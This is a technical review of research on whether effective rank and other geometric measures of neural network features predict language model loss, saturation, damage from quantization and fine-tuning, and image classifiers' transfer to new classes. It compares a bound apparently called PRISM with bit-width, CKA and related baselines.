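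Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which keeps any one direction in the head from growing much larger than the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues also cite research suggesting that it balances how quickly the vectors for different tokens rotate during training. Stronger decay gave higher head ranks at every model size. The 4- and 8-million-parameter models had the lowest loss with weak decay, probably because strong decay limits their already small capacity, while larger models benefited from somewhat more decay.

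Head rank also did not track loss consistently across the other settings. Changing the learning rate had a large effect on loss but little effect on rank. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, instead of 0 or 1%, gave a higher rank and a higher loss. More training data came with higher rank and lower loss, but batch size also grew in that sweep.

Weight tying, which makes a model use the same vectors for its input tokens and its prediction head, gives another example:

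| Parameters | Head rank, separate | Head rank, tied | Loss, separate | Loss, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 48.7% | 56.2% | 6.68 | 6.78 |
| 28 million | 74.4% | 81.0% | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| 75 million | 84.6% | 87.6% | 4.62 | 4.59 |

Tying raised the head rank at all three sizes, but it lowered the loss only at the largest.

These results don't rule out an effect of head rank on loss. If larger batches lowered the loss by raising the rank, controlling for batch size would hide a real effect. The opposite movements of rank and loss in several sweeps make a strong effect less likely, but other effects of the same settings could have outweighed it.

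### Low rank and late-training degradation

The idea that low rank harms language models comes largely from the Pythia models, the smaller of which get worse late in training. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found this decline, called saturation, in models of up to 410 million parameters. The 160-million-parameter model answered 79.6% of questions correctly on SciQ, a science test, at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last. In the models below 410 million parameters, the singular values of the language-modelling head grew more even during training, then one direction abruptly became dominant around the time performance fell.

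Godey and colleagues blamed the softmax bottleneck. An output head with $d$ input features can only produce a matrix of scores with rank $d$ or less, and they argue that predicting natural language well requires a higher rank. To test this, they froze several pretrained models and trained new heads of capped rank. Performance dropped noticeably when the cap was below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

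This experiment shows that a narrow head can limit performance. It doesn't explain why a model would improve for most of its training and then get worse, since the number of features never changes.

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) looked at the weights inside Pythia's layers instead of the head. They used CKA to compare each layer's output during training with its final output. After 20% of training, the average similarity was 0.7 to 0.8 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and about 0.5 in the two smallest. Layers whose weights had a higher effective rank tended to settle earlier. This link was strong for attention layers but weak for most feed-forward layers. Diehl Martinez and colleagues call it purely correlational, and it concerns how early a layer settles rather than whether the loss rises later.

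To separate low rank from saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia. The only architectural difference is that Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, while the OLMo model runs them sequentially. Late in training, Pythia's head rank fell sharply and its loss rose. The OLMo model showed neither change under the same training conditions. A second OLMo run, with 8 billion tokens and a batch size of 32, ended with a much lower head rank, but its loss did not rise.

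A low head rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. Neither is the small number of features, which Godey and colleagues had blamed, because the OLMo model has as few features as Pythia. But the two OLMo runs do not rule out every role for rank. Only the much shorter run collapsed, so neither shows what happens to a collapsed model after very long training. The rank also fell gradually in that run, whereas Pythia's fell abruptly. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel layout contributes to saturation, and note that the largest singular value of Pythia's head was much higher than in their own models.

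In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) put the link more cautiously, describing Godey's earlier work as showing that degeneration "can coincide" with a drop in performance. They now emphasize a problem with training, in which the head compresses the loss gradient from one entry per vocabulary token to one entry per feature before it reaches the rest of the network. In five model families, this step removed 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm. They suggest that this could help explain the unstable training of small models, but they did not test whether it explains saturation.

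### Does representation rank follow the rank of the task?

More complex tasks might need features that use more dimensions. If so, effective rank would indicate something about what a network had learned. Gowda and Mittal (2026) tested this in *Representations Have Trajectories* on 2,268 small networks, each of which had to reproduce a linear map from 64 inputs to 64 outputs. They varied the map's rank, which they call the task rank, from 1 to 64 and recorded the lowest rank observed in each network's features.

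The lowest feature rank did not correlate significantly with the task rank. The Spearman correlation was 0.004 for effective rank and 0.008 for stable rank.

The number of networks makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Half of them started with weight matrices of rank one. In about 42% of them, the features varied almost entirely along a single direction after one training step, and they never recovered. The median stable rank was about 1.00 for every task rank, so most networks were at the lowest possible value and could not have shown a difference. There were also only 32 training examples, so tasks of rank 32 and 64 both produced training outputs of rank 32.

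In a larger pool of 4,084 networks, Gowda and Mittal tested how well the final stable and effective ranks distinguished successful runs from failed ones. The ranks gave an AUC, the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, of 0.77. Training settings alone, such as the optimizer and depth, gave 0.95. The settings were also more informative than the geometry in the OLMo study.

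Near-total collapse, however, did coincide with failure in the 192 convolutional image classifiers that Gowda and Mittal trained. Every network whose narrowest layer ended training with an effective rank of 1.5 or less performed at chance. The researchers chose this threshold using the same networks, but features that vary along almost no direction can't separate ten classes well. Above the threshold, rank predicted accuracy poorly. One network reached 90% accuracy with a stable rank of 1.05 and an effective rank of 10.4. Another 18 kept a higher stable rank throughout training but never learned, because their gradients had vanished.

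### Do the results carry over to large models?

The OLMo models differ greatly from the language models people use. Even the 75-million-parameter ones in the weight-tying comparison had losses of about 4.6 nats, meaning they typically gave the correct token a probability of 1%. The smallest models have 786 vocabulary tokens for every feature and the largest have 66, compared with 31 in Llama-3.1-8B. Any problem caused by a narrow head should therefore be more severe in the OLMo models.

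The trends across the six model sizes do not show clearly what would happen at larger scales. As the models grew, head rank became less sensitive to batch size and less useful for predicting loss after quantization. But its correlation with ordinary loss, adjusted for the training settings, strengthened from 0.02 at 4 million parameters to −0.48 at 75 million. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their small models were more often trained with batches above the best size, where rank stays high while loss gets worse.

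If so, results from the small models would understate how well head rank tracks loss in a well-tuned large model. However, each of these correlations uses only 18 models. The paper marks −0.48 as significant, but with four control variables, the usual two-sided test would require a magnitude of about 0.53.

Lin and Sun score their quantized 8-billion-parameter models by comparing features before and after quantization, not by the original model's rank, so their results do not fill this gap. Godey and Artzi offer some evidence. They trained eight 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in a cap on the rank of the head, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. Loss improved with every doubling of the cap. The model with the highest cap reached the final loss of the model with the lowest cap using one sixteenth of the training data. Doubling the cap from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average score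 on other tests by 0.55 points, although Godey and colleagues had earlier found little benefit above 1,000 when they trained only the head.

The head's available rank therefore still matters in a model with 4,096 features. But a cap restricts the head more than a low effective rank does, because a head capped at rank 32 has no other directions to use. A full-width head that has collapsed still has weak directions, which can affect its predictions and grow with more training.

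## Comparing a model with its quantized and fine-tuned variants

Someone who has quantized or fine-tuned a model usually still has the original, so they can run both on the same text and compare their features directly. Lin and Sun used PRISM, their bound on the risk gap, to test whether such a comparison can rank variants by how much their loss has changed.

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Each model has six GGUF versions, ranging from eight bits per weight down to two, and three BitsAndBytes versions. INT8 uses eight-bit integers, while NF4 and FP4 are four-bit formats that space their 16 levels differently. Llama also has a four-bit GPTQ version. As a mild control, each model has a copy converted from one 16-bit format to another.

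Lin and Sun computed the bound and the risk gap on 512 examples from each of five benchmarks. MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice tests, TriviaQA and SQuAD require short answers, and GSM8K has maths problems with worked solutions. Each model processes the question and the correct answer without generating any text, and the loss covers only the answer's tokens. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so the MMLU sample has about 500 scored tokens, compared with about 52,000 for GSM8K.

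The Spearman correlation between the bound and the gap averages 0.875 over the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Lin and Sun repeated the test on five more models of similar size, and the average over all seven is about 0.79. The correlation is −0.02 for Qwen3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, where the gaps average only 0.0036 nats. Lin and Sun attribute this near-zero correlation to measurement noise.

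### Does the bound beat counting bits?

A developer already knows how many bits each variant uses, so ranking variants by bit-width requires no extra measurement. Lin and Sun don't report how well this ranking works, but their appendix lists the bound and the gap for every variant. In the table below, the first column of numbers comes from their paper. The other two are calculated from the rows in their appendix, using average ranks for variants with the same number of bits.

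| Model and benchmark | Bound, as reported | Bound, from printed rows | Bit-width, from printed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, ARC | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3, MMLU | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, SQuAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
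| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The recomputed correlations for the bound are slightly lower than the reported ones, probably because Lin and Sun used 12 Llama and 11 Qwen3 variants but merged them into 11 and 10 rows in their tables.

On average, the bound ranks these variants no better than bit-width does. It does slightly better on Llama (0.89 against 0.86) and slightly worse on Qwen3 (0.81 against 0.84). With 10 or 11 variants per combination, differences this small are weak evidence that either measure ranks them better.

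The bound's two poor results on Qwen3 come partly from its head term, which is zero for the BitsAndBytes variants. On MMLU, the quantized head adds about 86 nats to the bound for every Qwen3 GGUF variant with six or fewer bits. This makes the bound higher for the six-bit version than for the four-bit NF4 version, although the measured gap is only 0.009 nats for the six-bit version and 0.108 for NF4. Without the head term, the correlation on the printed MMLU rows rises from 0.70 to 0.84.

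Lin and Sun recognize this problem. They note that on ARC, the Qwen3 variants with an intact head rank almost perfectly among themselves. They say the GGUF variants also rank clearly better on their own, but the six printed GGUF rows give only 0.54, compared with 0.52 for all ten rows. The main exception is the three-bit version, which has a smaller gap than the eight-bit one.

Bit-width can't distinguish between 4-bit variants of the same model, so the bound could be more useful for choosing among them. The low correlation of 0.2 given earlier came from Llama on MMLU alone. Across all ten combinations, the tables contain 45 pairs of 4-bit variants of the same model tested on the same benchmark. The bound orders 29 of these pairs correctly and the feature term alone orders 33, while guessing would get about half right. This is some evidence that the features carry information beyond the bit-width,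 but the 45 pairs involve only seven quantized models, and the result could easily be different with seven others.

The correlation also depends on how widely the variants range in damage. Qwen3-8B-Instruct, whose printed results include no two-bit or three-bit variants, has the lowest average correlation of the seven models, 0.58. The other six average between 0.79 and 0.92. But a narrower range doesn't always lower the correlation much. Removing the two-bit and three-bit rows from the Llama MMLU table only lowers it from 0.87 to 0.85.

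### Checkpoints from fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Lin and Sun trained both models with LoRA on two tasks: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps up to step 300 and measured forgetting on 256 examples from each of the same five benchmarks. LoRA leaves the head unchanged, so the bound has only the feature term.

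The correlation between the bound and forgetting averages 0.831 for Llama. It is 0.958 after training on TruthfulQA, which implies about 0.70 after training on BBQ. In the BBQ run, forgetting on SQuAD levelled off early, and its correlation with the bound is only about 0.30.

Lin and Sun report that the pattern held in eight of ten combinations on Qwen3. The two failures are the BBQ run tested on MMLU and on TriviaQA, where the correlations are weak or slightly negative. TriviaQA loss had changed by only about 0.0035 nats at step 300. On MMLU, forgetting reached about 0.13 nats by step 75 and then stayed between 0.11 and 0.13. Lin and Sun argue that the later checkpoints differ only by noise, so there is nothing to rank. That seems fair for judging the ranking, but a developer would still want to know that forgetting had stopped and could not learn this from the bound.

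These correlations are also easier to achieve than they look, because all the checkpoints in one combination come from a single run, and both the features and the loss tend to drift further from the original model's as training continues. The step number might therefore rank the checkpoints about as well as the features do. Lin and Sun don't report this baseline, which is the counterpart of bit-width for quantization.

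The bound also doesn't reliably show which abilities have degraded most. After 300 training steps on TruthfulQA, Llama's bound was similar on ARC (148 nats) and SQuAD (143 nats), but its loss changed by 0.03 nats on ARC and 1.34 nats on SQuAD. All the reported correlations compare variants on the same benchmark, so they don't reflect this kind of error.

### CKA and SVCCA rank the variants equally well

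Lin and Sun used the same quantized variants to test older similarity scores. They ranked the variants by one minus the similarity, so a higher score means more change.

| Measure | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.899 |
| SVCCA | 0.899 |
| Procrustes distance, best rotation | 0.898 |
| Procrustes similarity, no rotation | 0.890 |
| Feature term, no rotation | 0.888 |
| Full bound, no rotation | 0.875 |
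| Full bound, best rotation | 0.906 |

No difference between the older scores and the PRISM quantities is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lin and Sun's explanation is that quantized variants of one model differ mainly in how badly their features are distorted, so any measure that rises with distortion will rank them in nearly the same order. The success of bit-width fits this explanation.

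CKA had done worse in earlier tests that changed networks in other ways. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed judging a similarity score by its rank correlation with differences in behaviour. They deleted important directions from the features, compared networks trained from different random starting points, and looked at performance on shifted data. CKA and scores based on canonical correlation, such as SVCCA, often performed poorly.

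*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), reports that when Ding and colleagues removed principal components from the features, CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Procrustes distance generally followed behaviour more closely.

CKA gives even more weight to the strongest directions than Procrustes distance does, because it depends on fourth powers of the singular values and Procrustes distance depends on squares. Suppose a network's features have a singular value of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 25 others, and a change deletes the 25 weak ones. CKA between the old and new features is 0.999, and Procrustes similarity is 0.894. If the head used the weak directions to tell classes apart, accuracy would fall to chance even though CKA stayed near 1.

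CKA can also fall when a model's behaviour hardly changes, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed in a 2023 paper on its reliability. According to Klabunde and colleagues, researchers could get CKA scores they had chosen in advance by altering the features of several layers, with almost no effect on the network's behaviour. High correlations on quantized models therefore don't show that CKA is reliable for other kinds of change, or for a model edited to score well.

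The survey also shows that the ranking of measures varies between studies. In one study, Procrustes distance and CKA matched behaviour better than canonical correlation. In another, the best measure was GULP, which compares the predictions of readouts fitted to each network.

The newer benchmark *ReSi* (2024) applies six tests to 24 similarity measures on graph, language and vision models. Some of the tests check whether models with similar features make similar predictions. To limit confounding, these tests use only models that differ in their random training seed. Quantized copies start from identical weights and keep the original order of features, so a measure's score on this benchmark may not predict how well it would rank them.

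### The same pass also gives the loss

The strongest practical objection to all of these measures is that computing the features requires running the variant on the test examples. If the correct answers are available, the same forward pass also gives the loss. Lin and Sun concede that, on a full reference set, measuring the risk gap takes no extra computation, so the bound doesn't save any.

Their reply is about small samples. In a separate experiment with new random draws, they computed each score on 8, 32, 128 or 512 sequences per benchmark and checked how well that score recovered the order of the gaps on all 512. In this table, the bound uses the best rotation, and a dash marks a value that Lin and Sun don't report.

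| Sequences | Llama, gap | Llama, bound | Llama, CKA | Qwen3, gap | Qwen3, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.795 | 0.932 | 0.903 | 0.755 | 0.827 |
| 32 | 0.825 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.878 | – |
| 128 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.928 | – |
| 512 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 1 | 0.827 |

With eight sequences, the bound recovers the final order better than the gap measured on those same sequences. Lin and Sun suggest this is because each token supplies 4,096 feature values but only one loss value. SVCCA fails at this sample size, with a correlation of 0.083, because it needs more tokens than feature dimensions.

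The bound's advantage disappears quickly as the sample grows, because more data improves the gap's ranking but not the bound's. On Llama, the gap catches up at 128 sequences. On Qwen3, it is already ahead at 32, assuming the bound's ranking changes as little between 8 and 512 sequences as it did on Llama.

It is also unclear why anyone would need to use only eight sequences. Lin and Sun timed the forward pass for 256 GSM8K prompts at 8.9 seconds on a single graphics card, so 128 prompts would take about 4 or 5 seconds. (Generating answers to the 256 prompts took 557 seconds, but the loss doesn't require that either.) The small-sample result therefore matters mainly when suitable examples are scarce. Bit-width needs no examples, and its average correlation on the printed Llama rows is 0.86, compared with 0.795 for the gap on eight sequences, although the two figures come from different draws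 of the data.

A better argument for comparing features might be that it can work without labels. For a multiple-choice question, the features at the answer position depend only on the prompt, and neither part of the bound uses the correct answer, so a developer could compute the bound on thousands of real user questions without an answer key. But the developer could just as easily compare the two models' next-token probabilities, which takes the same forward pass and also captures the effect of the head. Lin and Sun don't include that baseline.

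Most of these tests score fixed reference answers, but a deployed model generates its own, and an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer. To test this case, Lin and Sun had each Llama variant continue 100 GSM8K prompts, then scored both the original model and the variant on the variant's text. The correlation was 0.947, compared with 0.958 on reference answers. The gap here measures how far the original model's predictions differ from the variant's choices, not whether the answers are correct.

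### Tracing the change to scale, shape or head

Lin and Sun emphasize explanation, which the loss alone can't provide, more than ranking. They read the scale, shape and head terms as signs of different kinds of damage.

In quantized models, the shape term is typically about 7,700 times the scale term across the 360 combinations of model, variant and benchmark, and it is smaller than the scale term in only five. Scale is usually stable, but the average feature length of the two-bit Qwen3 rises from 273 to 318 on GSM8K. For every other Qwen3 variant, it changes by at most 7.5 on that benchmark.

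Scale matters more in fine-tuning. For Qwen3 trained on BBQ, the scale term on SQuAD was about half the shape term. Training Llama on TruthfulQA lengthened its features on all five benchmarks, but training it on BBQ shortened them on ARC and MMLU. On Qwen3, training shortened the features in nine of the ten pairs of task and benchmark, so the direction of the change doesn't reliably identify the training task.

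The head term can dominate when quantization is mild. For the six-bit GGUF version of Qwen3 on SQuAD, the feature term is 27 nats and the head term is 77. BitsAndBytes INT8 keeps the original head, and its total bound is 42 nats. Lin and Sun conclude that a dominant head term is a reason to quantize the head more gently or not at all.

That advice may be sound, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the terms add up to the bound and not to the actual gap in loss. One term may be much looser than the other, so a head term that makes up three quarters of the bound could account for much less than three quarters of the gap. A higher bound also doesn't always come with a larger gap. On SQuAD, the six-bit version's bound is 2.5 times that of INT8, and its gap is larger, 0.021 nats against 0.012. On MMLU, its bound is about twice as high, 118 nats against 56, but its gap is slightly smaller,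 0.009 against 0.010.

A more direct test would be to measure the loss of the hybrid model in the proof, which applies the original head to the variant's features. This is easy when there is no rotation, and it would split the actual change in loss exactly into a part due to the features and a part due to the head. Lin and Sun report only the bounds on these two parts. Of the remedies they suggest, they tested a penalty on shape changes during fine-tuning, but they say they have not tested those for scale and head.

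### Changes that the average loss can miss

So far we have measured harm by the risk gap, and older work supports using loss this way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* (2024) compared quantized chat models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Models with lower perplexity on ordinary text tended to have higher benchmark accuracy. The correlation was −0.892 on MMLU and −0.911 on GSM8K, but weaker (−0.583) on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The study included badly damaged two-bit models with perplexity above 38,000, and such extreme values make a high correlation easier to obtain.

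Average loss can hide a change in the model. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) quantized the inputs to each layer instead of the weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the real four-bit error with random noise of the same size left perplexity the same but made the drop in TriviaQA accuracy 3.1 times as large. Measuring only perplexity, or only the size of the error at those inputs, would have missed this difference. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10% to 23%.

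Individual answers can change even when accuracy doesn't. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) tested quantized GGUF models on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Accuracy stayed close to the original model's from eight bits down to four, but individual answers diverged noticeably, most of all on Winogrande.

Internal features can also change while the loss improves. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's features into a large set of patterns that researchers try to interpret. Rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B to seven bits lowered perplexity slightly but degraded 18.7% of the active patterns. This damage matters to anyone who relies on those patterns to monitor a model, and the risk gap would not measure it.

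Lin and Sun's tables may contain an example of the same problem. On SQuAD, the two-bit version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a gap of only 0.0144 nats, the second smallest of 11 and just below that of the eight-bit GGUF version. Yet the two-bit version's Procrustes similarity to the original is 0.81, the lowest of the 11. The correlation for this model and dataset is 0.52, which counts against the bound. But large gains on some tokens may have cancelled large losses on others. If so, the bound correctly flagged the model and the average loss was misleading. Accuracy on the same questions would help show whether this happened, but Lin and Sun don't report it.

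### Whether a change in effective rank predicts the gap

All the comparisons above use two feature matrices. A simpler method would be to compute effective rank before and after quantization and treat the change as a warning. One literature search found no study that tests whether the change in effective rank predicts the risk gap of quantized or fine-tuned variants.

In the closest result, Kulkarni and colleagues linked the rank of the original model's head to loss after quantization. They did not use the change in rank.

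There is a theoretical reason to doubt that the direction of the change would be informative. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, work out how quantization changes the covariance of a layer's features. Their paper is about whether quantization makes it harder to reconstruct faces, palm prints and irises from a recognition network, but this derivation applies to any layer. If $Z$ is the original feature vector and $E$ the error that quantization adds, the covariance changes by

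$$\operatorname{Cov}(E) + \operatorname{Cov}(Z, E) + \operatorname{Cov}(Z, E)^\top.$$

The first term can only add variance, while the other two can add or remove it, depending on whether the errors move features away from their mean or towards it. Errors of the same size can therefore raise or lower the variance along a given direction.

For example, suppose features vary along two uncorrelated directions, with standard deviations of 1 along the first and 0.5 along the second. Quantization adds a zero-mean error with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the second direction only, and this error is uncorrelated with the variation along the first. Effective rank here is computed from eigenvalues.

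| Error along the second direction | Variance along it | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| Pushes features away from the mean | 0.49 | 1.88 |
| Unrelated to the features | 0.29 | 1.70 |
| Pushes features towards the mean | 0.09 | 1.33 |

In the last three rows, the features have moved by the same root-mean-square distance, so without a rotation PRISM's feature term is the same for all three. Effective rank rises in two cases and falls in the third. The effect is greatest where the original variance is small, because the same change is a larger fraction of it. The size of the change in rank could be useful even if its sign is not, but the derivation doesn't show whether it is, and Liu and Zhu did not measure effective rank.

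Quantization can increase or decrease total feature size in practice. Lin and Sun found that Llama's average feature length on MMLU rises from 139.0 to 144.2 in the NF4 version and falls to 138.1 in the FP4 version. These figures don't show how effective rank changed, because effective rank doesn't depend on overall size.

Testing the idea would take little extra work when repeating this kind of experiment, since the feature matrices of both models are already in memory. Bit-width should be one of the baselines, because quantizing to two bits will probably change the spectrum more than quantizing to eight, whether or not effective rank is related to the loss.

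## Predicting failure on shifted or corrupted data

A model can also do worse when its inputs change, even if the model itself does not. Researchers can test noisy or blurred images of familiar classes using the network's own head, but the head has no outputs for classes the network never learned, so for those they fit a new linear readout to the frozen features. The distinction matters because, in the one study below that tested both, the geometric measures that best predicted accuracy on new classes did not carry over to corrupted images.

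### Falling rank across layers

Interest in this question grew out of comparisons between the layers of a single network. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted a readout to every layer of several image classifiers. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the readout on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the features. They measured compression by numerical rank, the number of covariance eigenvalues at least a thousandth as large as the largest. This rank fell to roughly the number of classes in the tunnel.

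They then fitted readouts for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with numerical rank. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel. ResNet-34 reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 20 when trained on CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 when trained on CIFAR-100.

This comparison can help someone choose a layer, but it is weak evidence that rank itself matters. Depth alone could produce the correlation, as it could in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison of layers.

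The effect also depends heavily on training. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 readouts for *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* For each network, they divided the accuracy on new classes at the second-to-last layer by the accuracy at the best layer. Averaged over eight datasets, this ratio was below 80% for 39 networks and at least 95% for only four. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average ratio from 64% to 78%. Deepening a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers lowered it from 89% to 69%. Training on more classes helped a great deal, even with the same number of images.

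Among eight widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Where tunnels exist, their layers may still contribute to accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues had found that they could swap a network's tunnel from before training on a second task with its tunnel from after, without losing accuracy. When Harun and colleagues repeated this with 100 ImageNet classes at low resolution, accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38%. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that in pretrained transformers, the best layer for a readout moved earlier as the new data became less like the pretraining data.

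*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) shows that shrinking the scores at the start of training affects both rank and transfer. One way to shrink them is to divide them by a constant before the softmax. The table gives the numerical rank of the final scores and the share of the best layer's accuracy on new data that has been lost by the last layer.

| Network and training data | Rank, normal | Rank, small scores | Accuracy lost, normal | Accuracy lost, small scores |
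|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

Smaller scores increased the loss in every row, but the rank of the scores does not explain the increase. On CIFAR-10, the loss nearly doubled while the rank stayed at 9. The last row had the largest fall in rank but the smallest increase in loss. The rank of the features might correlate better with the loss, since many feature matrices can produce scores of the same rank.

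### Neural collapse on old and new classes

Late in training, the features of each class often contract towards that class's mean, a process called neural collapse. The usual measure is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{P} \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between class means. A lower NC1 means more collapse. Computing it requires class labels.

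*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared layers of a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse had lower accuracy on four other datasets (correlation −0.60) but were better at detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77). Tight clusters leave more empty space where unfamiliar images can stand out. Whether collapse is a warning sign therefore depends on whether the network has to learn new classes or reject them.

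The relationship between collapse and transfer accuracy also depends on whether collapse is measured on the old task's classes or the new task's. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) measured NC1 on the labelled images of the new task and found that more collapse went with higher accuracy, including for CLIP. The two results are compatible because new classes are easy to separate when they form tight clusters, but tight clusters of old classes may mean that the network has discarded details the new classes need.

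The measure on new classes has limited practical use, though, because anyone with labels for those classes can fit a readout and test it on held-out images. Collapse on the training images also doesn't guarantee good accuracy on ordinary test images. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, cites collapsed networks whose test performance depended on the optimizer.

### Predicting transfer from familiar data alone

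A developer may have to choose between trained networks before knowing which new classes the networks will face. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested whether measures computed only on familiar data could guide that choice. They call these measures markers, by analogy with medical biomarkers such as cholesterol.

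Chou and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-19, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. They trained each architecture with SGD and with AdamW, trying four learning rates, four weight decays and three random seeds, which allows up to 48 networks per architecture and optimizer. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze the networks and fitted readouts for the classes of CIFAR-100. Further runs used other sizes of ResNet and VGG, or replaced CIFAR-100 with downsized ImageNet images.

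### Effective dimension, radius and utility

Three of the markers come from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate classes. Suppose someone projects the features of two classes onto a random subspace with fewer and fewer dimensions. Let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. The theory gives

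$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})},$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $D_{\text{eff}}$ the effective dimension, $R_{\text{eff}}$ the effective radius and $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ the effective utility.

To compute these, the method draws many random directions. For each direction, it finds the point in each class's cloud that matters most for the boundary. This point may lie between the actual images. These anchor points play a role similar to support vectors, the few examples that determine the boundary in a standard linear classifier. Effective dimension measures how many directions the anchor points vary along, and effective radius measures how far they vary relative to the class's centre.

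Utility lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a class is more compressed than separation requires. With two classes, a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is about 11. As a class shrinks to a point, its radius approaches zero and $R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}$ grows without limit. Separating two points still takes at least one dimension, so utility must also approach zero.

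A plain participation ratio gives every image the same weight. Suppose a class has 50 images. The features of 40 of them differ only along one direction, with half at +1 and half at −1. Each of the other ten lies at a distance of 1 along a direction of its own. The class extends along 11 directions, but its participation ratio is only about 1.5 because ten of those directions have just one image each. Those ten images are at the edge of the cloud, where anchor points tend to be, so they count for much more in the effective dimension than in the participation ratio.

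According to the formula, a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues expected that too low a dimension could still be bad for new classes, because the network may rely on a few shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them.

### How well each marker did

The conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the Pearson correlation between each marker and readout accuracy on the new classes for 16 settings, each with a single architecture and optimizer. The averages below are calculated from those correlations. A positive correlation means higher marker values went with better transfer.

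| Marker, measured on familiar test images | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Distance between images of a class | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| NC1 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.34 | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.15 | −0.96 | 0.76 |

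(One sentence on the poster has the direction reversed and links larger dimension and utility to failure. The correlations and the paper agree that smaller values are the warning sign.)

Participation ratio and numerical rank are averages over classes here, so they measure variation within each class. The effective rank of the whole feature matrix also reflects differences between classes, and these results don't show how well it would predict failure.

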